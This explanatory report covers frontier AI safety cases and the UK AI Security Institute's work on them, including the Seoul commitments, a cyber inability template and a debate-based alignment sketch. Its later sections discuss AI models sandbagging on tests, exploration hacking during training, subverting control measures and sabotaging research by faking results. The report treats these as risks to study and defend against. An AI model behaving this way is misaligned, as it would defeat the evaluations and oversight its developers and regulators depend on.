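# Confidential sharing of frontier AI safety cases with the UK AI Safety Institute

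## What is a safety case, and what is the UK AI Safety Institute?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies write them for nuclear plants, railways and petrochemical works, and more recently for self-driving cars. In 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute, a research body inside the British government, began to study what a safety case would look like for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Such a safety case could include details that a company would rather not publish, such as how it trained an unreleased model or where its safeguards are weak. A developer might therefore share it confidentially, giving it to government evaluators on terms that limit who may see it and what they may publish.

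### The definition

A safety case is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", which has to show convincingly, clearly and soundly that a system is safe for one particular use in one particular setting. The institute took this definition from Defence Standard 00-56, the UK Ministry of Defence's standard on managing safety. *Safety cases at AISI*, an August 2024 post that now carries the institute's later name, the AI Security Institute, gives the definition in full. The post also gives a shorter definition for AI, in which the setting can be a model's training as well as its deployment. A developer may need to know that a model is safe to train before any customer uses it.

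Under this definition, a model's safety depends on how it is deployed, so nobody can show that a model is safe in general. A model might be safe enough as a customer-service assistant behind a filter, but not after its developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because anyone could then remove the filter.

In the ministry's online safety guidance, a safety case brings together all of a project's safety information, and a separate report summarises the arguments (ASEMS, *Safety Case and Safety Case Report*, 2024). Writers on AI tend to use "safety case" for both. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), for example, describes safety cases simply as reports. A company that says it has shared a safety case may therefore have handed over only the summary, or the test results behind it as well.

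Buhl and colleagues, who wrote the paper at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, trace safety cases to the energy, petrochemical and transport industries. Safety in those industries used to mean following set rules for product design. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules gave a firm little reason to examine the safety of its own system as a whole. With a safety case, the reader assumes the system is unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it is safe. The developer can cite tests passed and good practices followed, but must also explain why they make the risk low enough.

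Usually the developer writes the safety case before a major decision, someone inside or outside the company reviews it, and it then goes to whoever makes the decision. Many industries use safety cases, but how well they work is uncertain. Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners think they are effective, but that there is little empirical evidence, and that some critics argue they give false assurance because a good one is so hard to write or to check.

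### The four parts, in one example

A safety case has a scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. Buhl and colleagues illustrate these four parts with a hypothetical general-purpose model that has a trillion parameters and is open to anyone with a free online account.

The scope describes the system and the conditions under which the argument holds. In this example, it covers how the company trained the model, who has access to it, and the AI monitor that flags suspected misuse to staff. People keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model, through better prompts or by connecting it to other software, so the example includes a margin for a year of such improvements and another for further training. Once real improvements have used up the margin, the company must prepare a new case.

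The objective is what the developer sets out to show, which in this example is that the model does not pose unacceptable risk. Risk is unacceptable if the model has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. This threshold is an illustration, not a rule in force. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that a case built on their pattern would be sound, even for near-term systems.

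Still, the size of the number helps to explain why a safety case has to be an argument. To confirm such a figure by observation alone, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, a developer would have to run the model for about thirty million years without a single event of that kind, so it has to support the figure indirectly.

The arguments are claims arranged in a hierarchy, so that if the lower ones are true, the system meets the objective at the top. The imaginary developer uses an inability argument, which claims that the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm, even if it tries. That claim is too broad to test, so the developer splits it into several capability red lines, which are abilities that would make a catastrophe possible, and argues that the model falls short of each. One red line might be the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon.

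The evidence then has to hold up each claim separately:

- A report on how the company searched for risks supports the claim that the list of red lines is complete.
- A consultation with named experts supports the claim that the lines are in the right place.
- Evaluations (tests that measure what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold) support the claim that this model is below them. The developer includes the method, the results and the script that ran the tests.
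- A report from outside testers who tried to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model is a check on the company's own results.
- A forecast from past trends supports the margin for later improvement.

The hardest step is probably the one from the arguments to the objective. The objective is a probability, while a red line is simply crossed or not, so someone has to explain why a model below every line has less than a one in ten million chance of causing a disaster in a given year. No evaluation yields that figure, so the explanation depends largely on the judgment of the experts who decided where the lines should go.

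### Frameworks, sketches and templates

A safety case covers one system, while a safety framework is a developer's company-wide policy for assessing and managing severe risks from all its models. The company typically names the dangerous capabilities it will look for, says how it will measure them, and sets thresholds above which it will add safeguards. Sixteen companies had promised to publish frameworks before an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025. By October 2024, when Buhl and colleagues wrote, four had done so: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic.

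A safety case can build on a company's framework. For example, a framework might commit the company to stronger safeguards once a model can carry out a certain type of cyberattack. In a safety case for its next model, the company could argue that the model can't yet do this. But showing that it had followed its own policy wouldn't be enough. It would also have to argue that a model below the threshold is safe enough to release, which a framework can leave unstated.

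Some developers had already written safety cases into their frameworks by August 2024, and the AI Security Institute pointed to two of them. Anthropic had included "affirmative cases" in its outline of rules for models at its fourth safety level, a tier for highly capable models. Google DeepMind had made a "safety case with red team validation" one of its levels of protection for deployment. A red team is a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses.

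People also use the term "safety case" for documents at different stages of completion. In a full case, the developer already has the evidence and applies it to a real system. In 2024 the institute thought that existing models lacked the capabilities needed for certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, and that arguments from capability evaluations were therefore enough for those risks. It thought a full case was not yet possible for significantly more advanced models, because the understanding of AI safety that such a case would need was still at an early stage.

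The institute worked on safety case sketches. A sketch is a best guess at how a safety case for a particular system or method might run, with some of the evidence assumed. One of the institute's examples concerns AI control, the use of restrictions and monitoring to contain a model that may not behave as intended. The argument might rest on a red team's failure to break the controls. The writer of the sketch has to specify where the model will operate, which controls apply to it, and whether the red team may keep refining its attacks after each failure. Many of these details are guesses, but the institute wanted them included because it thought readers could check a detailed argument for flaws more easily than a general one.

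A safety case template is a reusable outline of an argument, to be filled in for a particular system. It applies more widely than a sketch because it depends less on guessed details, but for the same reason it gives critics fewer specifics to challenge. The institute expected to need both templates and sketches.

The gap that made sketches necessary had not closed by the end of 2026. On 30 November, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, cited a letter in which the institute wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence that they would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The quoted remarks do not mention safety cases, but a developer that wanted to argue from safeguards in a full case for such a system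 would need that evidence.

### The institute

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same month it hosted the first major international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. The institute succeeded the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government body that worked on the safety of advanced AI. Its mission, set out in its founding document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), is to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" when AI advances quickly and unexpectedly. At the time, the companies that built the most advanced models did most of the testing themselves, and no one outside them, including governments, could verify the results. The department argued that government could not make good policy on a technology it understood so poorly.

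Two of the institute's three initial functions were to develop and run evaluations of advanced AI systems, and to do foundational research on AI safety, since evaluations alone might not reveal every risk. The evaluations would cover capabilities useful to criminals and other malicious actors, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and abilities that might let a system escape human control.

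The last function was the exchange of information, which is where sharing safety cases fits most naturally. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology saw a lack of clear channels for developers to tell government about their systems. It also noted that competition law and worries about intellectual property can limit what firms tell each other, and suggested that the institute could serve as a trusted intermediary. All of this was to be voluntary. The institute was not a regulator and would not declare any system safe. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that in November 2026 the institute still had no legal power to make companies share their models.

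On 14 February 2025, in a speech at the Munich Security Conference, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, keeping the abbreviation AISI. The new name was meant to reflect a focus on risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle said in the government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute's work "won't change". On paper, it did change somewhat, since the 2023 plans had included evaluations of biased outputs and the press release ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech.

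The research on safety cases started with autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act without human direction, and loss of control. Kyle's announcement mentioned neither, but the AI Security Institute still lists alignment, control and autonomy among its research areas, alongside cyber misuse and safeguards. It reports a technical staff of more than 100 and funding of £66 million a year.

The institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until 2026. On 22 July 2026 the government announced that it would divide that department's functions among other departments and move the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) presents the transfer as part of a wider move of AI strategy to the centre of government, which also brought a new AI Taskforce.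 Both changes have since taken effect. The government website's entry for the *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* says it existed until 2026, and the entry for the *AI Security Institute* lists the institute as part of the Cabinet Office.

Testing models before their release is still a central part of the institute's work. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament on 12 October 2026 that its scientists were evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He explained in the written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), that government cannot rely solely on the companies to assess the risks of what they build. The institute has also become a more public adviser. Burnham had it publish its November letter, and the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) commits the institute to publishing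 details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluating their models independently.

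## Did the institute ask developers in 2024 to submit safety cases?

The institute did not publicly ask developers to submit safety cases in 2024. In August it announced a research programme on safety case sketches and offered to work on them with AI companies and other researchers. In October, Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed that developers should share their safety cases with governments.

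The two are easy to confuse because some of the same people were involved in both, and because sixteen companies had promised in May to share some of what they could not publish with "trusted actors", including governments. The institute may have asked for documents privately, since it was already testing models from several developers, but no such request has become public.

### The Seoul commitments, May 2024

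On 21 May 2024, at a summit the UK and South Korea hosted in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises that includes publishing a safety framework. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the companies, which include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. More organisations joined later, and in February 2025 the government added them to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

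Under Clause VII, companies undertake to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the other commitments, unless publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still give the fuller detail to "trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate". The text is quoted from the copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents.

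The commitments do not mention safety cases, but they cover much of what a safety case would contain. Under clause IV, for example, a company continues developing or deploying a model only if it assesses that the remaining risk would stay below its own thresholds. A written argument for that conclusion would be most of a safety case. A company could meet clause VII by giving a government its safety case, but test results or a private briefing could also suffice.

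In the AGORA text, "home governments" means "the government of the country in which the organisation is headquartered", so the government in question need not be the British one. For Anthropic or OpenAI, it is the US government. Nine of the sixteen original signatories have their headquarters in the United States and none in the UK. Google DeepMind works from London, but it belongs to Google, and the UK government listed the two as a single signatory.

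The clause doesn't rule out the UK either, because "including" allows for other trusted actors, and an American company could decide that the British institute is one. The text doesn't define "appointed body", but it probably means an organisation chosen by the home government. For an American company in 2024, that might have been the US AI Safety Institute.

Clause I could also have given the institute a role, because it says companies should consider the results of evaluations by their home governments and by "other bodies their governments deem appropriate". The US government could have deemed the British institute appropriate. The US and British institutes had signed an agreement in April 2024 and later ran several joint tests, as Ilott and Leung report in *Our First Year*, a review by the British institute's director and chief technology officer. But clause I is about test results, and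 a company can let an outside body test its model without handing over its own safety argument.

In January 2025 Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, worked out what clause VII might mean in practice before a company starts training a model. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) lists eight kinds of information that companies could share, some with the public and some only with trusted actors such as home governments. The list includes the training run's dates and computing power, the data centre's location and the names of the groups that will test the model.

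On some subjects, a company could give the government more detail than it gives the public. For instance, it might announce that its security is good enough to meet its commitments, but tell only the government which of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND it has reached.

None of the eight items is a safety case. The closest is the model's expected capability level and an assessment of whether it will approach a risk threshold, which would be a central claim in an inability argument. Belfield argues that sharing would not burden companies much, because they already hold all of this information. This applies less to a safety case, because someone has to write the argument connecting the evidence to the conclusion. Buhl and colleagues expect the extra work to be mostly documentation for a company that already manages its risks well, and greater for one that does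 not.

### The institute's post, August 2024

Geoffrey Irving, who led the institute's work on safety cases, wrote the August post, *Safety cases at AISI*. He had joined in April 2024 after leading safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. He wrote that the AI Security Institute intended to "act as a hub for research on safety case sketches". Its staff would write sketches themselves and study how safety arguments might be structured. They would also advise other groups and bring together companies, civil society organisations and research labs to share their work.

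The institute would also evaluate and red-team sketches informally. Here the red team looks for gaps and open questions in an argument instead of attacking a model. A failed sketch would lead to more research but would not block a company's releases, because no release depends on a sketch.

When Irving wrote about finished safety cases, he suggested that developers could each build cases suited to their own technology, and he welcomed the plans that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already made. He did not ask developers for copies or say who outside the company should read the cases.

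A request would also have been premature for the much more advanced models that interested him most, since he thought nobody could yet write a full safety case for them. The institute was already running its own capability evaluations on existing models. It could have asked companies for their own written arguments based on such tests, but it probably needed them less than an outsider without access to the models would.

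The institute wanted to publish safety case sketches where possible, so that anyone could inspect and build on them. For more sensitive collaborations, it would arrange inspection by "a variety of parties with different expertise", and then "lift out components and lessons suitable for wider publication".

This part of the post comes closest to confidential sharing. A company that helped to write a sketch might reveal unpublished details of its training methods or safeguards, which could be as sensitive as anything in a finished case. But it would be sharing them as part of joint research, not submitting a case for a model it was about to release. Irving also left open who the inspecting parties would be and what terms would bind them. They might well include more than government evaluators.

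Two frontier AI labs had already started research collaborations with the institute. The institute did not name them in its post, and it mentioned Anthropic and Google DeepMind elsewhere without identifying them as the partners. It did name three other organisations it was working with. Apollo Research was working on evaluations that look at a model's inner workings, Redwood Research on AI control, and the Centre for the Governance of AI on the types of evidence a safety case could use. So the Centre was already a partner when its researchers published their own proposal in October.

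### Interviews, advertisements and calls for research, autumn 2024

The institute is not known to have asked developers for their safety cases in any interview, job advertisement or speech from 2024. Irving came closest in September, when TIME's *Geoffrey Irving* (2024) quoted him as saying that it "behooves" AI companies "to work with the government and provide information". He thought some pressure on them was appropriate and had already persuaded many to cooperate.

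Irving was then leading work on what to do if the institute's evaluations found serious dangers in a model. According to TIME, this might involve gathering solid evidence that safety measures were working and recommending how companies should deploy the model. A safety case would be useful for both. But he spoke only of information in general, and the voluntary commitments in the profile were to give the institute access to new models before release.

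In the same month, the institute was recruiting research scientists to work on safety cases. In its advertisement, it called this an "ambitious new pillar" of its work and predicted that safety cases could become an important tool, with companies setting out detailed arguments for the safety of their models. Successful applicants might try to write a comprehensive safety case for one hazard, develop new methods of AI control, or run joint research with companies and universities. They would also help decide how to get more safety case work done. The listed duties did not include reading cases that companies had submitted.

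The institute did invite companies to submit safety frameworks that autumn, for a conference it organised with the Centre for the Governance of AI. The conference was held in the San Francisco Bay Area on 21 and 22 November, for about 100 invited guests. The institute announced it on 19 September, according to a freedom of information request printed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024). AISI's call for submissions, *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks*, allowed companies that had signed the Seoul commitments to present current or draft frameworks, or parts of them, for feedback.

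This resembles a request for safety cases, but a framework contains no argument that a particular model is safe. The arrangement was also not confidential, because the audience would include other companies and researchers, and the organisers planned to publish most of the submissions.

The institute also used the conference to ask invited experts how confidential sharing should work. One suggested topic was what companies should disclose to the public, to select groups and "to governments only", and what procedures and infrastructure could ease worries about security and confidentiality. These were posed as open questions, so the institute had evidently not settled on a procedure by September 2024, or at least had not announced one.

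The institute did openly seek proposals on safety cases, but from academics. The programme described in AISI's *Academic Engagement* had three priority areas: safety cases, safeguards and the science of evaluations. Applicants sent a CV, a list of publications and a 500-word research statement. Projects usually lasted four to six months, and their results were to be public.

Irving likewise wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that he spent most of his time on research into safety cases for loss of control. He described this research as mapping out arguments for models of different strengths. He wanted to bring risks and uncertainties into the open so that governments and society could make informed decisions, which fits the preference for publication in his August post. In November, Ilott and Leung mentioned safety cases only once in their review of the institute's first year, as a subject on which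 the institute was looking for research partners.

### The proposal to share with governments, October 2024

In the October 2024 paper, Buhl and colleagues explicitly advised developers to share safety cases with people outside the company, "especially governments (e.g. AI Safety Institutes)". They also suggested that developers consider sharing versions, redacted if necessary, with outside researchers, the public and the businesses that build products on their models.

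The paper names no particular institute. It covers the United States, the UK and the European Union, so an American developer could have followed its advice by going to the American institute alone.

Sharing was one of several recommendations to developers. The recommendations also included writing safety cases for their next generation of models, starting each case early in development and updating it after release. Developers could begin by spelling out the arguments already implicit in their safety frameworks and in model cards, the documents that companies publish to describe a model. They should also promise not to deploy future generations until a safety case had passed the company's own internal review.

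Buhl and colleagues also recommended that governments encourage companies to produce and share safety cases, for example by securing voluntary commitments, and set up agreements and a secure way to receive the documents. Governments could reduce the cost to companies by funding or writing templates and case studies. The paper suggested that governments consider offering feedback only "in the longer term", so companies might at first not hear whether their safety cases were sound.

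A developer can still build trust with a government by sharing a safety case, because it explains why each piece of evidence matters, while a bundle of test results leaves the reader to work that out. The government would learn how leading companies try to keep their models safe, and could use that knowledge to write rules and standards for other developers. Buhl and colleagues made this second point about a legal duty to submit safety cases, but it also applies to voluntary sharing if enough companies take part.

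Buhl and colleagues expected the first safety cases to be somewhat experimental and warned decision-makers not to rely on them until the methods were more robust. They still thought developers should write them, because the methods were unlikely to improve without practice.

Irving had been less hopeful about such practice. In the August post, he called experience with safety cases for less capable models "helpful but insufficient", because many details would be different for more capable ones. The Centre's researchers agreed that inability arguments were unlikely to remain the main kind. They still wanted companies to start with inability arguments, while the institute focused on sketching the arguments that would have to replace them.

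The October paper also suggests that there had been no request. Buhl and colleagues cited Irving's post as a sign of government interest in safety cases and as an example of government research, but not as a call for submissions. They also recommended that governments secure voluntary commitments to share safety cases. This is not proof, but they were well placed to know, since Buhl was already writing another paper with Irving, a safety case template for the risk that a model could help with cyberattacks.

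### The institute's position, February 2025

In February 2025, the institute published *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a post by Marie Buhl, the first author of the October paper, with Irving and two others. It introduced a longer paper, *Safety Cases*, by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, on how safety cases could help companies keep the Seoul commitments. In the post, Buhl and her colleagues judged that safety cases were for the moment "likely most useful for internal company decision-making". They added that developers might later show their safety cases to third parties and publish a version of them, as companies already did with model cards.

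In the simple process they described, a writer sends the safety case to a red team, which either returns it with criticisms or approves it and passes it to the decision-maker. The decision-maker can also send it back.

The examples in the post are mostly about ordinary work inside a company. Engineers deciding whether to train a model to refuse questions about stealing from a bank could consult the safety case as it develops. If someone posts a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) on social media, the staff handling it could check whether the existing safety case already covers the problem. Only one example involves an outside reader. In it, a developer checks a new system against its safety framework and then sends the safety case to a third party for red-teaming. Buhl and colleagues did not say who the third party would be. It could be the institute, but it could also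 be an auditor or a research organisation.

The February post is more cautious than the October paper about who should see a safety case. In October, Buhl and her co-authors at the Centre told developers to share safety cases with governments, beginning with the next generation of models. In February, Buhl and her co-authors at the institute treated sharing as a future possibility and did not mention governments as recipients. The texts are compatible, since the October paper also gave safety cases a large role inside companies. The change may have come about because a think tank that recommends sharing is only giving advice, whereas a government institute that does so is in effect asking for the documents, and companies would expect it to be able to read them properly and keep them secure. The February post does not give this or any other reason.

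They did say in February that it was not yet possible to write "full and correct safety cases", because nobody knew how to make robust arguments that frontier AI systems are safe. In the August post, Irving had applied this limit only to models significantly more advanced than those of the time. On the February view, a developer could have sent the institute only a partial safety case.

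## What did the institute hope to learn from safety cases?

The institute wanted to know what argument could show that a much more capable model is safe, and which parts of that argument nobody could yet support. Capability tests could not answer these questions, because a highly capable model may be safe or unsafe for reasons the tests don't measure.

### Where capability tests run out

Capability tests can support an inability argument as long as the model fails at even the easiest steps of a serious attack. Once the model can do those steps, the developer needs a different reason to think it is safe, such as evidence that users can't get past the safeguards or that the model won't attempt harm on its own.

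UK AISI explains in its *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* that confidence in an inability argument should fall gradually as a model's scores approach the danger threshold, because the threshold may be in the wrong place or the tests may not measure the abilities that matter. A more capable model might also sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test. Safety cases for more capable models still need some inability claims. For example, a developer that relies on safeguards against misuse still has to argue that the model is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally.

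In an April 2025 talk, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Jacob Pfau, a researcher on the institute's alignment team, described the usual practice as training models on tasks where people can check the answers, then using them on tasks where people can't and hoping they still behave well (Pfau, 2025). He said running more tests would not be enough, because test sets cover only some of the behaviour that matters. A mathematical proof that a model behaves well on every possible input would solve the problem, but Pfau thought this would be hard to achieve. He hoped instead for a proof that training makes a model safe if it runs to completion, plus experiments showing that the training had run to completion.

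Irving took up this work because he thought safety research was moving too slowly compared with AI. He wrote that every existing technical approach still had important milestones to reach before anyone could rely on it with confidence, and that researchers had known about many of the problems for years. He blamed market pressure more than bad intentions. He told TIME that even labs that want to prioritise safety are "not in a position where that's easy to do", so he turned to helping companies and governments coordinate. Written safety arguments could help them do so, since people who distrust each other's conclusions can still agree on which premise is missing.

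### The expected evidence and the disagreements

In its August 2024 post, the AI Security Institute expected safety cases to combine several types of evidence. These included experiments, conceptual arguments or mathematics explaining why a safety method works, and failed attempts to break it. Other evidence would concern the deployment, the possible harms and the company itself. A full case might argue that the company has a good safety culture and that the relevant staff have the right training.

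A red team may find nothing because it lacked skill, time or a reason to try hard. A developer that cites failed attacks as evidence of safety therefore also needs to argue that the team was capable and well motivated.

The institute also hoped to bring disagreements among researchers into the open. Its post listed five questions on which they were far apart:

- Will sufficiently capable models try to subvert the measures meant to control them?
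- Can people supervise models that are better than they are, if other AI systems help them?
- Can formal proofs of safety scale up to frontier models?
- Will AI performance level off before severe risks are possible?
- How much formal structure should a safety case have?

Irving saw the disagreements as a reason to start early, though he did not expect anyone to have high confidence in the 2024 sketches. Models have since kept improving in at least one dangerous area. By March 2026 they were surpassing experts on critical security tasks, according to The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*.

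### The cyber inability template

The institute's most complete early example is a template for arguing that a model is too weak to add much to the risk of cyberattacks. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues published it in November 2024 as *Safety case template for frontier AI*, a joint project of the institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI. They wanted to write out the argument that developers already make implicitly when they cite capability tests as a sign of safety.

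The template sets out its hierarchy of claims in a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. When the writer splits a claim into narrower ones, the split usually depends on a side-claim, for example that the list of narrower claims is complete. The writer also records "defeaters", or reasons the evidence might not support a claim.

The top claim is that deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues did not set a numerical threshold for "unacceptable" because they thought nobody could yet reliably measure a model against one. A number would have made the claim look more rigorous than the evidence allowed. They also left it to others to decide how much risk is acceptable given the system's benefits.

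The claim then splits into one about conventional attacks, which use known techniques, and one about novel attacks. The developer can't test for attacks nobody has imagined, so for these it relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case and an emergency plan for taking the system offline. The two defeaters here are that harm might come faster than the monitoring can catch it, and that a company has strong commercial reasons not to shut down its own product. If the company has published the model's weights, it can't effectively take the model offline.

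For conventional attacks, the developer describes risk models, which are specific ways the AI model could contribute to harm, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with several weeks and up to $1,000 to spend, who wants to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer claims the AI model could not raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience.

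The developer only has to test the easiest risk models, on the theory that an AI model that can't help with easy attacks is unlikely to help with hard ones. This is plausible but not certain, since an AI model can be good at some difficult tasks and poor at simpler ones. The developer might also overlook a method of attack because governments keep it secret.

Developers won't test a model by letting it attack a real power station, so they use proxy tasks that should predict success in a real attack. In this case, the tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. One set covers discovering vulnerabilities and another covers exploiting them. To interpret the scores, the developer needs to know how well people at each skill level do on the same tasks without the model, ideally from an experiment. But volunteers in a study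 may be less motivated than real attackers, and evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model does badly.

The final claim is that the model's test score did not exceed the apprentice baseline. This result counts only if the evaluators ran the test correctly and drew out the model's full ability. They can fail to draw it out because they put in too little effort or because the model is sandbagging. Training the model on examples of successful solutions can help with both problems, but a hostile state might have better examples and could then get more out of the same model.

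The template gives no evidence for some of its assumptions. One is that too little effort and sandbagging are the only important reasons a model might be underestimated. Another is that the proxy tasks are adequate if the choice of tasks and the thresholds are adequate. The template also deals mainly with attackers becoming more skilled. Goemans and colleagues left the possibility that AI lets them attack more often or on a larger scale to later research.

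### Finding the weakest link in an invented result

Suppose a developer gives a model 50 vulnerability-discovery tasks. In an earlier experiment, apprentices without AI help solved 20 on average, so the developer sets the threshold at 20. The model solves 18, and the developer concludes that it falls short of the dangerous capability.

A reader with the full safety case can check each step behind this conclusion, and so far the argument is well supported. Outside experts chose the tasks and published their reasons. A second group repeated the experiment with apprentices and got almost the same average. An independent reviewer read the transcripts and found no errors in the scoring.

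The testing log shows a problem that someone who saw only the final score would miss. The model solved 9 tasks on the first attempt, 14 after the evaluators improved the prompts and 18 after they gave it extra software tools. They then stopped because the release date was near. Goemans and colleagues recommend that, for the most demanding tests, evaluators keep improving their methods until the gains become small. Here the last round added four tasks, and another like it would take the model to 22, above the threshold. The weakest part of the safety case is therefore the claim that the evaluators had drawn out the model's full ability. The developer could respond by testing further or by setting a lower threshold.

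The reader could also put rough numbers on these doubts. Say the reader is 95 per cent confident in the tasks, 95 per cent in the baseline and 99 per cent in the scoring, but only 50 per cent in the effort to draw out the model's ability. If these doubts are independent and all four claims must be true, overall confidence is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.50 ≈ 0.45.

Removing all doubt about the tasks would raise this figure only to 47 per cent, whereas raising confidence in the final item to 95 per cent would bring it to 85 per cent.

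In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) did a similar calculation on an expanded, seven-component version of the part of the template about detecting a novel attack and taking the model offline. To be 95 per cent confident in the conclusion, they needed to be 99.3 per cent confident in each component, and they doubted that anyone could reach such levels where a claim depends on future events. One claim, that the company would take its system offline within a day of the safety case failing, requires a forecast of what its executives would do. Confidence might be higher if several independent arguments supported the same claim, since they would not all have to succeed.

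Barrett and colleagues also had fifty copies of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, play experts and estimate how likely each of eight defeaters was to hold. The estimates were between 62 and 73 per cent for seven of them, and 19 per cent for the eighth, that a scheming model could get around the training meant to reveal its abilities. The estimates barely changed when the researchers repeated the exercise, but copies of one model probably share its blind spots, so this is better evidence of consistency than of accuracy. They also expected developers to reduce most of these doubts with further work.

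The template quickly became outdated. In November 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought that models at the time were very unlikely to be able to sandbag. Six months later, UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* reported early signs of related capabilities in recent models. When the best models surpass experts on important security tasks, it is hard to see how developers could argue that the models wouldn't help a data analyst.

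### The debate sketch

The institute's sketch, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, May 2025), is for a kind of model that an inability argument can't cover. It describes a hypothetical AI company that uses a somewhat superhuman agent for its own research. The agent works for perhaps twelve hours in a datacentre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper, and the company then resets the datacentre. The main worry is that the agent would sabotage the research, for instance by faking results.

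The company trains the agent through debate. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, a judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that a person could recognise a flaw in a superhuman system's answer once an equally capable opponent points it out, even if they could not have found it themselves. In practice, a model that simulates human judgement would do most of the judging.

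The safety argument has four main claims:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well, to the point where neither debater could gain much by changing its approach.
2. When both sides play that well, the system gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low during use, because the training continues.
4. The setting is one where that many errors can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

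The fourth claim compares the number of bad actions the company should expect with the number that successful sabotage would take. If, for example, the agent takes 10,000 actions and one in a thousand is bad, the company should expect about ten bad actions. That might be tolerable if successful sabotage took 200 bad actions, but not if it took five. Buhl and colleagues assumed that the agent would use each error to do as much harm as possible. The company therefore also has to reset the datacentre between runs, or the agent could spread its sabotage over many runs.

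Several premises lack evidence. The biggest gap concerns "exploration hacking", in which a model avoids certain winning strategies during training so that training never reinforces them. For example, it might hold back a good counterargument to keep people from learning of it. The first claim requires a guarantee that this hasn't happened, and Buhl and colleagues did not know how to get one. They called it "mostly a hunch" that exploration hacking was the main obstacle to the first claim, and left the box for evidence blank.

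They left another box blank for stability, the assumption that small changes in the probabilities used in a debate don't change its outcome. This gap is less dangerous because, in the form of debate they had in mind, an unstable question gets no answer, which would make the system less useful but not less safe. They were also relying on that form of debate, which was then unpublished, to stop a dishonest debater from winning with an argument whose flaw is too hard for either side to find.

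Human judgement is another weak point. Random mistakes by judges should cancel out over a long training run, but shared biases would not, and the model could learn to exploit them. Experiments had found that debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information the judges lacked. So far, this benefit had not appeared when judges and debaters had much the same information.

Buhl and colleagues concluded that the argument was not strong with current techniques. It also covers only uses where a few mistakes do little damage, which probably excludes the most dangerous superhuman systems. They still thought it might apply to early systems that help with safety research under careful conditions.

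Specialists in safety assurance have also had doubts about the method. Feakins (2026) argued in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that alignment researchers' safety case sketches had neglected lessons from established safety work, and offered a case study on deceptive models and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities as a better foundation.

### Choosing what to research

The institute used gaps in safety case sketches to decide what to work on. Its research agenda, which techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) dates to 6 May, lists work on safety cases as conceptual research that helps the institute prioritise experiments. The institute also drafts sketches to find gaps in methods for containing misaligned models.

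*UK AISI’s Alignment Team*, posted the following day, describes the team's plan. The team takes a proposed safety method, writes out the argument that it would make a model safe, and looks for premises nobody can support. It tries to turn each one into a problem that specialists in fields such as game theory or complexity theory can solve without understanding the whole argument. The team thought there were already enough of these problems to occupy ten times as many theorists.

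One proposed experiment on exploration hacking is to train models to hold back on purpose and see which methods detect it. Another is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's rewards barely fall, it was probably not holding back. To address human bias, the team wanted a form of debate that stops a model from asking judges about subjects on which the judges are likely to be wrong, even if nobody knows those subjects in advance.

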